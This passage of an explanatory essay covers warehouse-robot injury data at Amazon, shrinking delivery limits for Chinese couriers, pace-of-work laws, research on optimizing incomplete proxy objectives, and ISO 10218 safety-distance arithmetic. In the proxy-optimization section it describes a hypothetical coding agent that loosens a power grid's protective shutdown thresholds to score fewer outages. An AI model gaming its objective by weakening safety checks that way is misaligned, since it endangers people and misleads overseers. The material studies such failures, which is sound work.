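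### Robots and injuries at Amazon

Pickers in Amazon's conventional warehouses walk to the shelves, while in its robotic warehouses, robots carry the shelves to pickers standing at a station. This removes the walking and some of the heavy lifting, but pickers repeat a smaller set of movements. The investigative reporter Will Evans told Scott, in *Amazon automation could be making some warehouse jobs more dangerous*, that Amazon had expected walking pickers to pick around 100 items an hour, and that with robots the figure was up to 400.

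Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, compared injuries at warehouses with and without robots. They drew partly on records covering more than 150 warehouses from 2016 to 2019, according to International Business Times UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026). Robotic sites had 40 per cent fewer severe injuries and 77 per cent more non-severe ones.

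*Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (George Mason University, 2025) distinguishes between severe and non-severe injuries. Severe injuries, such as broken bones and bad falls, cause people to miss work. Non-severe injuries include sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems, which often lead to lighter duties.

Whether total injuries rise depends on how common each kind was before. Suppose a conventional warehouse has two severe and four non-severe injuries per 100 workers each year. With the study's percentage changes, it would have 1.2 severe and 7.1 non-severe injuries, so the total would rise from 6 to 8.3. If it had started with four severe and two non-severe injuries, the total would barely change.

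Burtch and colleagues attribute the rise in non-severe injuries at least partly to a faster pace of work. The rise was especially marked in busy periods such as the winter holidays and Amazon's Prime Day sale. This supports their explanation, because a warehouse has much the same robots and layout in busy and quiet weeks. But busy weeks can also bring overtime and inexperienced staff, and both could cause more injuries even at the same pace.

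The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic sites described the work as less physically exhausting, but some reported picking targets two or three times as high as those at conventional sites. Some said they burned out or "zoned out". Nobody verified these posts, and people who post about their jobs may not be typical, but the reported targets are consistent with Evans's account.

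The study cannot show that robots alone caused the difference. Amazon decided which warehouses got them, and those sites may have differed from the others in age, products or how carefully they recorded injuries. Statistical adjustment can only correct for differences recorded in the data. The warehouse records also end in 2019, before Amazon introduced some of its newer machines, including robots that move among staff instead of in restricted areas.

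A survey at another American retailer suggests that robots do not always make the work heavier. Kowalski (2025), in *Unfulfilled*, compared answers from 1,506 hourly workers at 16 warehouses that used robots, conveyor belts or hand-pulled carts. The company sold the same products and used the same job roles at every site. Compared with workers at the cart sites, those at the robot sites reported less control over their tasks, less variety and less support from colleagues, but similar physical and mental workloads. Answers from the robot sites were close to those from the conveyor sites.

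Kowalski's survey measured workers' opinions of their jobs rather than injuries, so it does not contradict the Amazon study. People who stood at a station while robots brought them shelves, as at Amazon, reported higher physical demands than people who walked around with a mobile robot. The confined station may therefore add strain beyond what the target causes.

### Which injuries each side counts

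Amazon and its critics cite injury rates that cover different injuries. Amazon reported in 2026 that its global lost-time rate, which covers injuries that keep someone off work, had fallen by 70 per cent since 2019. Its recordable rate, which covers every work injury that needs more than basic first aid, had fallen by 43 per cent.

The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, reached a much less favourable result in *Failure to Deliver* (2025). It calculated 5.9 serious injuries per 100 full-time workers at Amazon's US warehouses in 2024, compared with 3.0 at other companies' warehouses. The coalition counts an injury as serious if the worker misses work or has to move to light duty, so its figures include many injuries that Burtch and colleagues call non-severe.

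The coalition's figures for all of Amazon's US warehouse and delivery sites, taken from the company's own reports to OSHA, show why the two accounts differ so much:

| Year | Lost-time injuries per 100 workers | Light-duty injuries per 100 workers | Other recordable injuries per 100 workers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| 2021 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 7.9 |
| 2022 | 1.7 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 6.9 |
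| 2023 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| 2024 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 6.0 |

Lost-time injuries fell by more than half over these years, while light-duty injuries rose by over a third. Injuries may have become milder, or Amazon may have found lighter work for more injured people who would once have stayed at home. Giving them lighter work isn't necessarily bad for them, but it lowers the lost-time rate without preventing any injuries. Light-duty injuries aren't trivial. In 2024 they involved about 1.7 million days of restricted work, or roughly 58 days per injury.

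The measured fall in Amazon's injury rate also depends on the starting year. The coalition starts from 2020, the last full year before Amazon promised to halve the rate, and finds a fall of about 10 per cent. Measured from 2021, the fall is 24 per cent.

The two sides also disagree about whom to compare Amazon with. Amazon compares itself with the average for warehouses with more than 1,000 employees, but the coalition points out that Amazon employs 79 per cent of that group's workers. Amazon objects that competitors file their injuries under different industry codes and that the reporting categories are subjective (The Nation, 2024).

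In 2023, Amazon's warehouses had fewer lost-time injuries per 100 workers than other companies' warehouses (1.1 against 1.4), but more injuries that led to light duty (5.1 against 1.6). If Amazon offered light duty more readily, some cases would move from the first category to the second, but that would not make its combined rate double that of other companies (6.2 against 3.0). Differences in what companies record could still explain part of the gap. The Senate report alleged that Amazon's first-aid staff kept some injuries out of the records by not referring people to doctors. In Associated Press' *Amazon Prime Day is a major cause of injuries for warehouse workers* (2024), an Amazon spokesperson denied systematic under-reporting and said that a six-month OSHA investigation had found no intentional or systemic errors.

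Most of these figures combine robotic and conventional sites, so they cannot show how robots affected injuries. An earlier analysis by the coalition separated the two. According to OnLabor, the analysis found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, 54 per cent more than at conventional sites. This is compatible with the 40 per cent fall in severe injuries reported in the study, because the coalition's count includes light-duty cases, which the study found to be more common.

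### A limit that Amazon calculated

In 2021 an internal Amazon study called Project Elderwand estimated that a picker could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift, or 194 an hour, before her risk of a lower-back injury rose (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*). If each item takes at least one such movement, a worker picking 400 items an hour would pass 1,940 movements in less than five hours.

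The study team proposed a way to keep pickers below that number. Amazon never enforced the limit, which would have been a hard constraint, and workers told the committee that they regularly exceeded it. The Senate report says company documents gave the effect on "customer experience" as a reason. ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns* reports different explanations from Amazon, which cited "technical reasons" related to the proposed software and said a pilot had shown the measure was ineffective.

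Another internal study, Project Soteria, examined the effects of Amazon's decisions in the first year of the pandemic to give workers more time off and pause discipline for missing speed requirements. It recommended permanent changes to the time-off and discipline policies to reduce injuries. According to the Senate report, Amazon's leaders rejected the recommendation and redirected the project towards raising productivity without increasing injuries.

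The new instruction also limited injuries, but to their existing number. If engineers then made a station safer, the company could speed up the work until injuries returned to that number and still meet its goal.

The injury figures give some support to the original recommendation. Amazon's total injury rate was 6.6 per 100 workers in 2020, after the company had relaxed the pressure, and 7.9 in 2021, after it had restored it. But much else changed in warehouses during the pandemic, and the project studied time off and discipline together, so the rates do not show how much a slower pace alone would have helped.

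### Delivery times in China

China has more than ten million couriers, according to City News Service, citing the news agency Xinhua. Meituan and Ele.me dominated food delivery when the magazine Renwu investigated it. A former manager of a Meituan delivery station told Renwu that the longest time allowed for a three-kilometre order fell from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. An Ele.me rider in Beijing recalled that his shortest limit for two kilometres dropped from 32 minutes to 30 one day in October 2019. Across the industry, the average delivery time fell by ten minutes between 2016 and 2019.

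A limit of 38 minutes for a three-kilometre delivery can be dangerous, even though the ride takes only 12 minutes at 15 kilometres an hour, the legal limit for electric bikes in China's cycle lanes. The 38 minutes include the time the restaurant takes to cook, and Meituan's system usually gave a rider three to five orders at once. Five orders mean ten stops, and a delay at the first can make the rider late for several others. Riders also told Renwu that the navigation directed them against the traffic, and sometimes through walls.

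Beijing Review's *How can food delivery people's working conditions be improved?* (2020) reports that delivery platforms penalised riders who were even one second late and used their punctuality to decide who got more work. One Shanghai rider estimated that obeying every traffic law would halve the number of orders he could deliver in a day. Another rode against traffic on almost every order, which he thought saved him five minutes each time.

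The reporting doesn't establish how much of the shortening came from software that learned from riders' times. Chuang's summary attributes it to machine learning that repeatedly pushed for shorter times, which would match the invented loop. But the station manager described three "speed up" notices from the platform, so people at Meituan may have chosen at least some of the cuts. Either way, the riders' earlier speed would have made the next limit look achievable.

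Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the magazine Renwu that shrinking time limits were the main cause of the rise in riders' accidents. The police figures Renwu cites are weaker evidence for this. In Shanghai, for example, a rider was killed or injured about every two days in the first half of 2017, and Chengdu police recorded 196 accidents involving riders in 2018. These figures show that riders were often hurt, but they come from different cities and years and aren't adjusted for the number of riders or deliveries, so they don't show how much the shorter time limits contributed.

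The model also handled bad weather poorly. Renwu found that a single storm could disrupt the system so badly that staff had to intervene manually, and an Ele.me supervisor admitted that these interventions made conditions harder for riders.

Both platforms responded within about a day of publication. Ele.me let customers offer to wait an extra five or ten minutes. Critics said this passed the responsibility to customers. Ele.me also promised to stop penalising late deliveries by couriers with good records. According to Sixth Tone, Meituan promised an eight-minute buffer so that riders could slow down in traffic. Meituan also said it would extend delivery times, or stop taking orders, in bad weather. Riders complained that the unrealistic navigation remained.

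A buffer lasts if the platform adds it after every new prediction, rather than once. In the invented example, if Meituan added eight minutes to its limits once and then kept updating them from riders' times, the feedback loop would erase the whole gain in eight months. If it added the eight minutes after every prediction, riders could meet the limit at a normal speed, and the loop would stop.

Chinese regulators then addressed the time limits. In July 2021 the country's market regulator and six other bodies told food delivery platforms not to use the "strictest algorithm" to assess riders. Platforms were to take a middle value when setting order numbers and punctuality rates, and to relax delivery times where appropriate. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies that dispatch work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest. In November 2024 the internet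 regulator began a campaign in which it told platforms to publish how they estimate delivery times and not to shorten those times in ways that raise the rates of lateness, traffic violations and accidents. Meituan later said it would phase out deductions from riders' pay for lateness by the end of 2025.

Basing the time limit on a middle value is gentler than basing it on the fastest riders, but if most riders speed up, the middle value falls and the next limit can fall with it. A fixed minimum would be more reliable. A platform could calculate how long an order takes at legal speeds, with normal waits at the restaurant and the lift, and never set a limit below that. Riders who broke the law to finish sooner would then not shorten the time other riders are allowed.

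### Laws that limit the pace

In the United States, no federal rule limits how often a worker may repeat a movement. The New Republic's *Amazon Warehouses Are Relentless, Dangerous Workplaces* explains that OSHA issued an ergonomics standard at the end of Bill Clinton's presidency, but Congress repealed it in 2001, and the agency cannot legally issue one that is substantially the same. Regulators therefore have to rely on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards.

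This duty is hard to apply to speed. In 2022 Washington State fined Amazon $60,000 after inspectors found that the pace of work at a warehouse in Kent increased the risk of injury. Amazon said that a judge in the state later dismissed similar claims by the regulator, and that OSHA had agreed in a settlement to withdraw all but one of its own ergonomic citations. The December 2024 settlement still required Amazon to strengthen ergonomic protections at the sites it covered.

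California took a more specific approach with a law on warehouse quotas, in force since January 2022. The New Republic's *Regulating Amazon’s Warehouse Algorithms Is About More Than Injuries* describes the law's two main parts: companies must disclose their productivity requirements, and they may not impose quotas that interfere with workers' use of the toilet or their protection under health and safety laws. The law also protects meal and rest breaks and forbids employers from punishing workers for missing an unlawful or undisclosed quota.

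The rule on breaks is a hard constraint, and an inspector can test it with arithmetic. If a picker needs ten seconds for each item and has to pick 330 an hour, the picking takes 55 minutes. If walking to the toilet and back takes eight minutes, she cannot go without missing the quota, so the quota is unlawful. At 300 items an hour she has ten minutes to spare and the quota passes, although she still picks an item every ten seconds for the other 50 minutes.

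The law thus does more to protect time away from the work than to limit its pace. A dangerous pace violates the law only if it also conflicts with a safety law, and safety laws set few numerical limits. California's own rule on repetitive-motion injuries requires an employer to act only after more than one worker doing the same job has been diagnosed within a year.

In the best-known enforcement case so far, the state fined Amazon $5.9 million in 2024 for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed, arguing that it had no fixed quotas because it evaluated workers against their colleagues. The labour commissioner answered that the law was meant to prevent exactly this kind of system. If a manager disciplines the slowest 5% of staff, each worker has an unwritten target that rises whenever the others speed up.

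The law's effect on injuries is unclear. Amazon's national injury rate has fallen since 2021, but California is only one state, and the company was also changing its equipment and training during those years. A useful test would compare Californian warehouses with similar ones in states without a quota law, and count injuries that led to light duty as well as those that led to lost time.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, covers delivery platforms and other companies that organise work through an app. It generally does not cover ordinary warehouse employers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, so it is too early for evidence of its effect.

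Most of its safety article requires platforms to assess the risks that their automated systems create, including accidents, physical strain and psychological harm, to check that their safeguards are adequate, and to introduce suitable protective measures. A platform that judged its own measures suitable could do all of this and still set a limit that a careful rider cannot meet.

The same article also prohibits platforms from using automated systems in a way that puts "undue pressure" on workers or otherwise endangers their health. This is written as a hard constraint, but the directive does not specify how much pressure is undue. Until courts or national regulators define the phrase in measurable terms, such as a minimum delivery time, a programmer cannot build it into a dispatch system.

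The safety article protects only people who count as employees. The directive makes it easier for riders to claim that status by presuming employment where a platform directs and controls their work, but a genuinely self-employed rider gets none of the article's protections. Separately, platforms must review the effects of automated decisions on all riders at least once every two years. Time limits can change much more often than that, and in the invented loop the platform would reset the limit 24 times between reviews.

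## A mathematical model of what happens to anything an objective omits

In the invented delivery loop, the platform counted the minutes riders saved but not the risks they took to save them. A mathematical model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives conditions under which an incomplete objective causes this kind of steady loss, and conditions under which the loss leaves people worse off. The model also helps distinguish shrinking safety margins from accidents in which a machine had no record of a person.

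### Attributes, resources and a proxy

The model describes the state of the world as a list of numbers. Each number measures an attribute, which is something people want more of, such as a warehouse's throughput, the clearance around its staff or the rest they get. True utility is a single score for the whole list, and it rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

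The attributes share limited resources. Raising any attribute uses more of these resources, and only states within a fixed budget are possible. Once a warehouse has used all its floor space, for example, nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another.

The designers cannot list everything people value, so they give the machine a proxy objective that includes some attributes and omits at least one. The machine then changes the world step by step to raise the proxy as high as the budget allows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing about how it finds those steps, so the mathematics could equally describe a learning algorithm, a route planner or a company whose managers and software adjust targets together.

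A state s is a list of L numbers. It is possible only if every number is at or above its floor and C(s), the state's cost minus the budget, is at most zero. True utility U(s) depends on all L numbers, while the proxy depends on only J of them, where J < L.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that ranks content on an online platform. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. These attributes are linked because users' attention is limited. When the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting value. The same happens with every other pair of attributes.

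### Throughput against clearance

Suppose a planner divides 10 units of floor space between throughput, x, and clearance for people, y. True utility is ln x + ln y, but the planner's objective includes only x. The natural logarithm, ln, has diminishing returns, so a unit of clearance matters most when little is left.

| Throughput x | Clearance y | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
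| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

If the warehouse starts with 2 units of throughput and 8 of clearance, the planner's first changes are improvements by everyone's standard. An even split is best, but the planner continues past it because throughput is still rising. Raising throughput from 9.9 to 9.99 units is a gain of less than 1 per cent, but it cuts clearance by 90 per cent. The planner makes this trade because its objective gives clearance no value.

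An engineer who tested the planner only during its first three units of change would have accurately observed throughput and true utility rising together, but would have had no warning of what came later.

### Why the planner does not stop early

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state.

The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the planner has settled while some clearance remains above the minimum. Removing a little of that clearance frees floor space without changing the proxy, which does not count clearance. Using the freed space for throughput then raises the proxy, so a better state was available and the planner had not settled. The planner can therefore settle only when clearance is at its minimum.

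This result describes where the machine ends up, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note may not be bad. If people cared very little about clearance, a warehouse with almost none might suit them well.

### When the end point is harmful

A further theorem describes when optimising the proxy does harm. Its main condition is, loosely, that going far enough in any direction always leads to an impossible or undesirable state. Formally, for every level of utility, the states that are within budget and reach that level must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. If this holds, then for any level of utility, however low, optimising the proxy eventually pushes true utility to that level or below, provided an omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

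Diminishing returns satisfy the main condition if each attribute contributes separately to utility and to cost, an extra unit always costs at least some minimum amount, and the utility gained per unit of cost shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference where Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper appeared, complained that its result follows largely from its assumptions. In the reviewer's paraphrase, moving arbitrarily far lowers utility without limit unless it is possible to move that far without such a loss. This is a fair description, but the theorem still identifies facts that people can check, the most useful of which is the floor.

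The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that guaranteeing a minimum level of the omitted quantity can prevent the harm. Suppose a fence stops the planner from taking the last 3 units of clearance. The planner then stops at 7 units of throughput and 3 of clearance, where true utility is 3.04. A warehouse that began with 2 units of throughput and 8 of clearance ends up better off, but one that began with an even split ends up worse off.

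Neth therefore proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted attribute starts above its floor and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. When it holds, optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they were at the start. A plant manager could test this by asking whether the site would be worse than it is today if clearance shrank to the minimum its fences allow, however much the site produced.

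Neth's condition also covers harms that have a limit, which the compactness condition excludes. In the example, true utility falls without limit as clearance approaches zero because the function uses a logarithm, which is not a realistic measure of injury. Harm with a worst case, such as a single death, cannot become arbitrarily large, but it can still leave people far worse off than before.

Neth notes that these results describe the long run, and that predicting how soon the harm arrives would require further assumptions about the optimiser. A slow optimiser might never push what the objective omits to its minimum during a warehouse's lifetime.

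### Holding the omitted attributes still

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some changes to the set-up remove the problem. In one, the machine must keep every omitted attribute at its starting value. If the named attributes also have the same value in the proxy as they do to people, any gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. In a warehouse with 3 units of throughput, 5 of clearance and 2 unused, the planner could raise throughput to at most 5, which would lift true utility from 2.71 to 3.22.

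This requires the machine to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept is difficult. Another reviewer of their paper added that it is often undesirable. If a tree is growing nearby and the proxy omits its height, the machine has to keep cutting the tree to hold the height constant. Similarly, a warehouse system required to keep the number of people in an aisle constant could do so by stopping them from leaving.

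Holding an attribute constant also preserves whatever was wrong with it at the start. Amazon's revised instruction for Project Soteria, for example, treated injuries this way.

### Updating the proxy

In another version of the model, a person inspects the state at regular intervals and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the machine off. This alone guarantees very little, because the machine might sacrifice a huge amount of clearance for a tiny gain in throughput before anyone looks. The only way to rule out a loss is to switch the machine off immediately.

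Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the machine is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only as far as its gains require. The person should then name the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the true utility gained per unit of resource. In the warehouse, the sensitivities are 1/x for throughput and 1/y for clearance. When throughput is 2 and clearance is 8, the sensitivities are 0.5 and 0.125, so the person should name throughput. When both attributes are at 5, the sensitivities are equal, and it is time to stop.

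The inspections must also be frequent enough to match the machine's speed. If the planner shifts one unit an hour from clearance to throughput, it passes the best split after three hours, and utility falls below its starting level after six. An inspection at the end of an eight-hour shift would find no clearance left. Flo, who summarised the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, found it interesting that the frequency of updates matters even when the machine's changes are reversible. It matters more when they are irreversible, as with an injury. The machine must also not hinder the person who updates it.

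Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. At each inspection the person names the most and least sensitive attributes, and the machine holds all the others constant. Suppose 12 units are divided among throughput (6), clearance (1) and rest (5), and true utility is the sum of the logarithms of these amounts. True utility starts at 3.40. Clearance is the most sensitive attribute and throughput the least, so the machine evens them out at 3.5 each, which raises true utility to 4.11. Evening out throughput and rest next raises it to 4.15. Further rounds approach the maximum of 4.16, reached at 4 units each.

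A major objection is that the person needs to know the sensitivities, which depend on the true utility function. A designer who had that function could give it to the machine. The NeurIPS reviewer who raised the example of the tree made this point, and Neth adds that some attributes may be impossible to measure. The objection is strong against the promise of reaching the best state but weaker against modest corrections, since a supervisor may be able to tell that clearance has become the scarcest thing on the floor without a formula for everything else.

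Neth suggests a less demanding method, "chill optimization". People start with the best proxy they can devise, stop when things get worse and then try to build a better one. They only need to know whether true utility is rising or falling. Even this can be hard to tell, because a proxy's effects may be delayed and other events may cause a decline. Strain injuries, for example, can take months to develop, and by then a warehouse may have changed its targets, staff and equipment.

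### Limiting how strongly the machine optimises

Some researchers propose to limit the optimiser itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study machines with a fixed objective that scores outcomes rather than actions. They imagine a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and scores better when there are fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. Outages fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

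A less capable agent would be safer here, because it would struggle to produce a change that the grid's engineers accepted. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, making a highly capable agent safe requires the designer to supply a prohibitive amount of information about what people want, yet a suitably weakened agent can do better than the baseline with a proxy that contains very little of that information. They call this result "Goldilocks' Law". Their method keeps the agent's behaviour close to the best possible without any knowledge of the environment or of people's wishes.

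The main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This is unrealistic, since someone who objects to one blackout will probably object to a similar one the next day. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value, and they argue that the amount of information would remain very large. The grid example requires only an agent skilled enough to change the thresholds and a score that improves when the agent changes them, so it does not depend on that estimate. Similarly, a production line produces more after somebody switches off its light curtain.

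### Counting everything, but with the wrong weights

An obvious fix is to add clearance to the objective. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines a machine that values every attribute people value but trades them off at different rates than people do.

Suppose the warehouse planner maximises a weighted sum of ln x and ln y. With equal weights, it picks the even split. With weights of 70 per cent on throughput and 30 per cent on clearance, it settles at 7 and 3, where true utility is 3.04, a small loss. With weights of 99 and 1 per cent, it settles at 9.9 and 0.1, which leaves very little room for people. The planner that gave clearance no weight passed through this same state without stopping.

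Cross and colleagues' theorem concerns efficient states, in which no attribute can rise without another falling, and assumes that attributes cannot grow or shrink without limit. If people rate at least one efficient state at or below some level, there is a proxy that increases with every attribute but still brings true utility down to that level or lower as the optimiser becomes more powerful. In their example, the objective of a restaurant's software increases with both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction, but one possible set of trade-offs between them leads the software to sacrifice satisfaction completely.

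This result is weaker than the one for omitted attributes. When an objective omits clearance, every such proxy drives clearance to its minimum if the machine settles. Cross and colleagues prove only that harmful proxies exist when the objective includes clearance, and they acknowledge that they don't show how likely training is to produce one. Including an attribute in the objective is therefore still worthwhile, but its weight acts as a penalty rather than a hard constraint.

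The same paper includes a simpler model that is relevant to testing. Two trains approach a junction, and a machine controls two switches. Of the four possible settings, people rate the three safe ones 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the one that causes a crash 0. The machine gives the safe settings the same ratings but rates the crash 1.0, so a powerful optimiser chooses the crash. With ten switches there would be 1,024 settings, and a machine with one such error would agree with people on 99.9 per cent of them. Cross and colleagues prove that if people rate no state as perfect, only complete agreement rules out this kind of error.

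They suggest designs that do not maximise, such as a quantilizer, which selects an action from a top fraction of the options. Suppose the warehouse planner picks a throughput at random from the top tenth of the range, between 9 and 10. True utility then averages about 1.25, instead of falling without limit. But one choice in ten would still leave less than 0.1 units of clearance, so people on the floor would still be at risk.

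### Which accidents and workplaces the model fits

The model fits a workplace if taking something from people helps the system achieve its objective, and if the system searches hard enough to find such gains. Neither condition held at Flat Rock, where hitting Robert Williams saved no time and the controls apparently followed a fixed sequence. At Tempe, Uber's engineers set the braking limits themselves, and at Jimblebar a control room operator ordered the truck's turn. Better optimisation would not have made any of these dangers steadily worse.

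The planner in the example has no information about clearance, just as the hypothetical warehouse table has no entry for the technician. But each unit of clearance the planner removes allows more throughput, whereas driving a robot into the technician does not, so whether the machine can detect people does not settle the question.

The metre of unused floor along the warehouse wall fits the model well, and so do work rates. A picker's shift has a fixed number of minutes, so if the software counts items but not recovery, each minute of rest is available for more picking. The delivery loop also fits, because its monthly updates correspond to the model's repeated search.

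The model still fits imperfectly because it keeps the budget fixed, whereas new equipment can change what is possible. Amazon's shelf-carrying robots, for example, may have raised output and made severe injuries rarer at the same time. The model describes how a system uses the possibilities it already has, and it can't predict whether an invention will add new ones.

A site could look for this pattern by recording throughput and the smallest clearance each week. If clearance shrinks every time an update to the planner raises throughput, the planner is probably using up the margin. If near misses don't correlate with the updates, the site should look first for people the system cannot register.

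### Limited machines and human correction

Machines in factories and warehouses can do only a few things, and people can change their settings. One reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper saw this as a reason to reject the whole set-up. The reviewer thought the model assumed a machine that could do almost any task, while engineers build real systems for specific tasks and test each objective until the system performs acceptably. The reviewer also doubted that a single score can represent what people want from broad tasks.

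The objection works well against any forecast of unlimited harm from a warehouse planner, because a machine that can only choose routes has a limited effect on the world. But it can still do a great deal of harm within those limits. Choosing routes is enough to use up the metre beside the wall, and the content-ranking system in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example also has one narrow job. There is some experimental support too. According to Neth, when Gao and colleagues trained AI systems with a simplified reward model, they saw similar curves, in which true performance eventually falls as the proxy rises.

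Human correction is already one of the model's remedies, so the reviewer partly agrees with the paper. They differ on whether ordinary engineering provides enough correction. Testing before launch happens when the proxy and true utility may still be rising together. Later corrections help only if somebody checks often enough, measures the right thing and can stop the machine.

The model also assumes that the person making the corrections wants true utility to rise. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave the problem of combining several people's preferences to future work, but that problem is central in a warehouse because the company sets the target and the picker bears the strain. More frequent inspections would not have solved it at Amazon, which had already estimated how many repetitive movements a picker could safely make but never enforced that number as a limit.

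## Keeping a robot at a safe distance: the ISO 10218 standard of 2025

A planner that gives no value to clearance will keep reducing it until it reaches a minimum that somebody else has set. For industrial robots, engineers can calculate this minimum in metres using the method in ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for these machines. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised the standard in February 2025. The revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

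### Who follows each part

Part 1 is for robot manufacturers. In it, ISO (2025) treats a robot as partly completed machinery, because an arm has no task until somebody adds a gripper, a program and something to work on. Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that add these things and lay out the cell around the robot.

The requirements of Part 2 apply to whoever does the integration, including the many factories that buy the equipment and assemble it themselves. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, warns that these factories may think Part 2 does not concern them. Nelson Shea leads the ISO group responsible for the revision and works for Universal Robots, which makes robot arms that often run without fences.

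ISO cannot enforce either part. Companies follow them because a customer or a law calls for it, or because doing so helps them show that a machine is legal.

At Flat Rock, Litton argued that keeping untrained people out of its rack was Ford's job. Under Part 2, an integrator cannot rely on the customer in this way. The integrator must design the safeguards and then supply a handbook that describes the remaining risks. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) explains that the handbook for a cell that monitors people's distance from the robot must cover stopping distances and the number of people.

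### What changed in 2025

According to Nelson Shea, the main change is that the standard now states explicitly what careful readers could already infer from the 2011 edition. This is clearest for safety functions, which are control functions, such as stopping an arm when somebody opens a gate, whose failure would raise the risk of injury. The old Part 1 required only a few, and the new one requires more than 20.

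Hartmann and colleagues also found that the list of tasks an integrator must consider in a risk assessment grew from 10 to 22. The old list concentrated on operation, setting and maintenance. The new one adds commissioning, software integration, reinstallation and disposal, among others, so the assessment covers more of the people who work on a robot only occasionally.

Part 1 now divides robots into two classes. In a Class I robot, the arm weighs at most 10 kilograms, exerts at most 50 newtons (about the weight of a five-kilogram bag) and moves at no more than 250 millimetres a second. All other industrial robots are in Class II. Class I controls have lower requirements because a failure is less likely to injure anyone.

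Most of the rules for people and robots that share a workspace come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification published in 2016. ISO has now moved them into ISO 10218 and replaced the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", which covers the robot, its tool, its workpiece and its program together. It changed the term because a light arm with rounded edges may be harmless while it stacks boxes of tissues but dangerous once somebody fits a blade to it.

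### Adding up the minimum distance

Speed and separation monitoring is one way for people and robots to share a workspace. Sensors measure the distance between the robot and the nearest person, and the robot slows down or stops before that distance falls below a minimum. In the 2016 specification, ISO defined this minimum as the shortest permissible distance between any hazardous moving part of the robot and any person in the shared space.

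The calculation assumes that a person is walking straight towards a robot arm that is moving straight towards her. The arm does not start to slow down until the sensor has detected her and the controller has responded. She keeps walking during this time and while the robot brakes to a stop. The engineer adds up the distances they both travel, then adds allowances for how far her hand or arm could reach past the sensor before being detected and for possible errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

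For example, a person walks at 1.6 metres per second (m/s) towards a robot moving at 1.0 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Robot's travel while it reacts | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Robot's stopping distance | Given | 0.15 |
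| Reach past the sensor | Given | 0.20 |
| Error in the person's position | Given | 0.10 |
| Error in the robot's position | Given | 0.05 |
| **Minimum distance** | | **1.24** |

The minimum distance is S = v(T + t) + wT + b + C + E, where v is the person's speed, w the robot's speed, T the reaction time, t the stopping time, b the stopping distance, C the reach allowance and E the sum of the two position errors.

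This sum dates from the 2016 specification. Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO moved the specification's formulas into Annex L of the new Part 2. The annex is normative, so an integrator who uses this method must apply the annex to claim compliance with the standard. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a paper on governing robots that use AI, gives the same six terms.

The safe distance for a light curtain at the edge of a cell is simpler to calculate because the curtain stays in one place. The engineer multiplies a fixed approach speed by the total stopping time and adds a reach allowance. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives that allowance as eight times the amount by which the smallest object the curtain can detect exceeds 14 millimetres. A curtain that detects objects as small as 30 millimetres therefore needs an extra 128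 millimetres of distance.

This method comes from another standard, ISO 13855, whose 2024 edition revises the formula and covers distances that change as a machine moves. But Part 2 of the robot standard cites the 2010 edition, and under ISO's rules a dated reference refers only to the edition cited. An integrator should therefore record which edition a calculation follows.

### Faster robots need more room

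If the robot in the example always brakes equally hard, its stopping time grows in proportion to its speed and its stopping distance grows with the square of its speed. At higher speeds, the person also has more time to walk towards the robot before it stops.

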